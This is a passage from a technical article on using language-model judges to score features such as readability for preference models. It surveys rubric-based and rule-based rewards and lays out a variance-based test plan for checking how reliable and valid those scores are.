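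Fitted weights can combine such answers, just as they combine ratings. In OpenAI's 2024 work on rule-based rewards, a model estimated the probability that short statements were true of a reply, for example that a refusal contains an apology or sounds judgmental. A linear model with fitted weights turned these probabilities into a reward, which was added to a standard preference model's score to train another model. The statements were general enough to apply to many requests.

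More recent systems often write separate questions for each request. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a baseline in which a model is given only the request and writes four to seven questions that can each be checked independently. *Autorubric* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion to limit halo effects, and the results serve as rewards in training. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites similar rewards from 2025 and 2026 for following instructions, software engineering and reasoning about images.

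Scores depend heavily on the choice of criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) scored the same responses with criteria written by models and by people, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.33 to 0.55. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to select a small set of criteria that best separate strong answers from weak ones. Scoring with this set takes less computation and is more consistent. However, the method can't add a criterion that nobody wrote, and it relies on agreement between models, which may share their mistakes.

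Narrower questions don't fix problems with the numbers themselves. Jo and colleagues tried a detailed rubric, and it did not make scores less sensitive to the rating scale, though it still asked for a number on every dimension. Yes-or-no answers avoid the scale but don't show how strongly a feature is present, unless the developer uses the probability of "yes" as the score.

### A test plan for one feature

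Suppose a developer wants to use readability as a feature in a preference model. A random sample of 200 queries with two replies each is enough for the first five steps. The replies should come from the generator whose output the preference model will judge, because the reliability of the scores depends on how much the replies differ.

| Step | Procedure | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Score every reply twice with the same prompt | Variance between runs |
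| Reword | Score again with two or more prompts that have the same meaning | Variance due to wording |
| Rescale | Score again on a different scale, converted to the same range | Variance due to the scale, and lost detail |
| Change the context | Keep the content and change the language, or put other texts in the prompt | Offset and stretch between contexts |
| Compare with human labels | Have two people rate a random part of the sample | Validity, leniency and compression |
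| Refit the weights | Fit the preference model with scores from different prompts | Dependence of the weight on the scorer's errors |

Half the average squared difference between two runs estimates the variance between runs, $\sigma^2_e$. The same calculation for two wordings, after removing any constant shift, gives $\sigma^2_w + \sigma^2_e$, so the wording's share follows by subtraction. If the results are 0.4 and 0.6, the wording contributes 0.2. With $V$ wordings and $R$ runs of each, and independent errors in the two replies, the error variance of their difference is

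$$2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_w}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{VR}\right).$$

With one run of one wording, the error variance of the difference between two replies' scores is 1.2. Averaging three runs of that wording reduces it to 0.67, while averaging one run each of three wordings reduces it to 0.4 with the same number of calls. Comparing the error variance with the variance of the observed differences shows how reliable the scores are for choosing between replies. The same calculation can be used to check the effect of changing the scale, along with a count of the pairs of replies that change order or become tied.

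In the context step, a translation that is as easy to read as the original should get the same score. A constant gap between the two scores is an offset, and a gap that grows or shrinks with the score is a stretch.

When two people rate the same texts, dividing the scorer's correlation with one of them by the square root of their correlation with each other estimates how closely the scorer follows their shared judgement. The same people should also rate factuality. If the scorer's readability scores follow the human ratings of factuality more closely than those of readability, the feature is mislabelled, and averaging won't fix that. Plotting human ratings against scores shows leniency (scores that are too high) and compression (scores in too narrow a range), which calibration can correct.

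Refitting needs far more data. With 200 pairs, the standard error of a weight would be about 0.14, as large as many of the weights themselves. With 10,000 training pairs, it falls to about 0.02, or somewhat higher if the features overlap. Scoring those pairs with a second wording takes 20,000 calls for one feature. The developer then fits the model once with each wording's scores and once without readability, and compares the weights and the accuracy on held-out pairs. If a weight changes sign between wordings, the developer can't use it to tell what people like. If accuracy stays the same without readability, the developer can drop that feature and make one fewer call for every reply.
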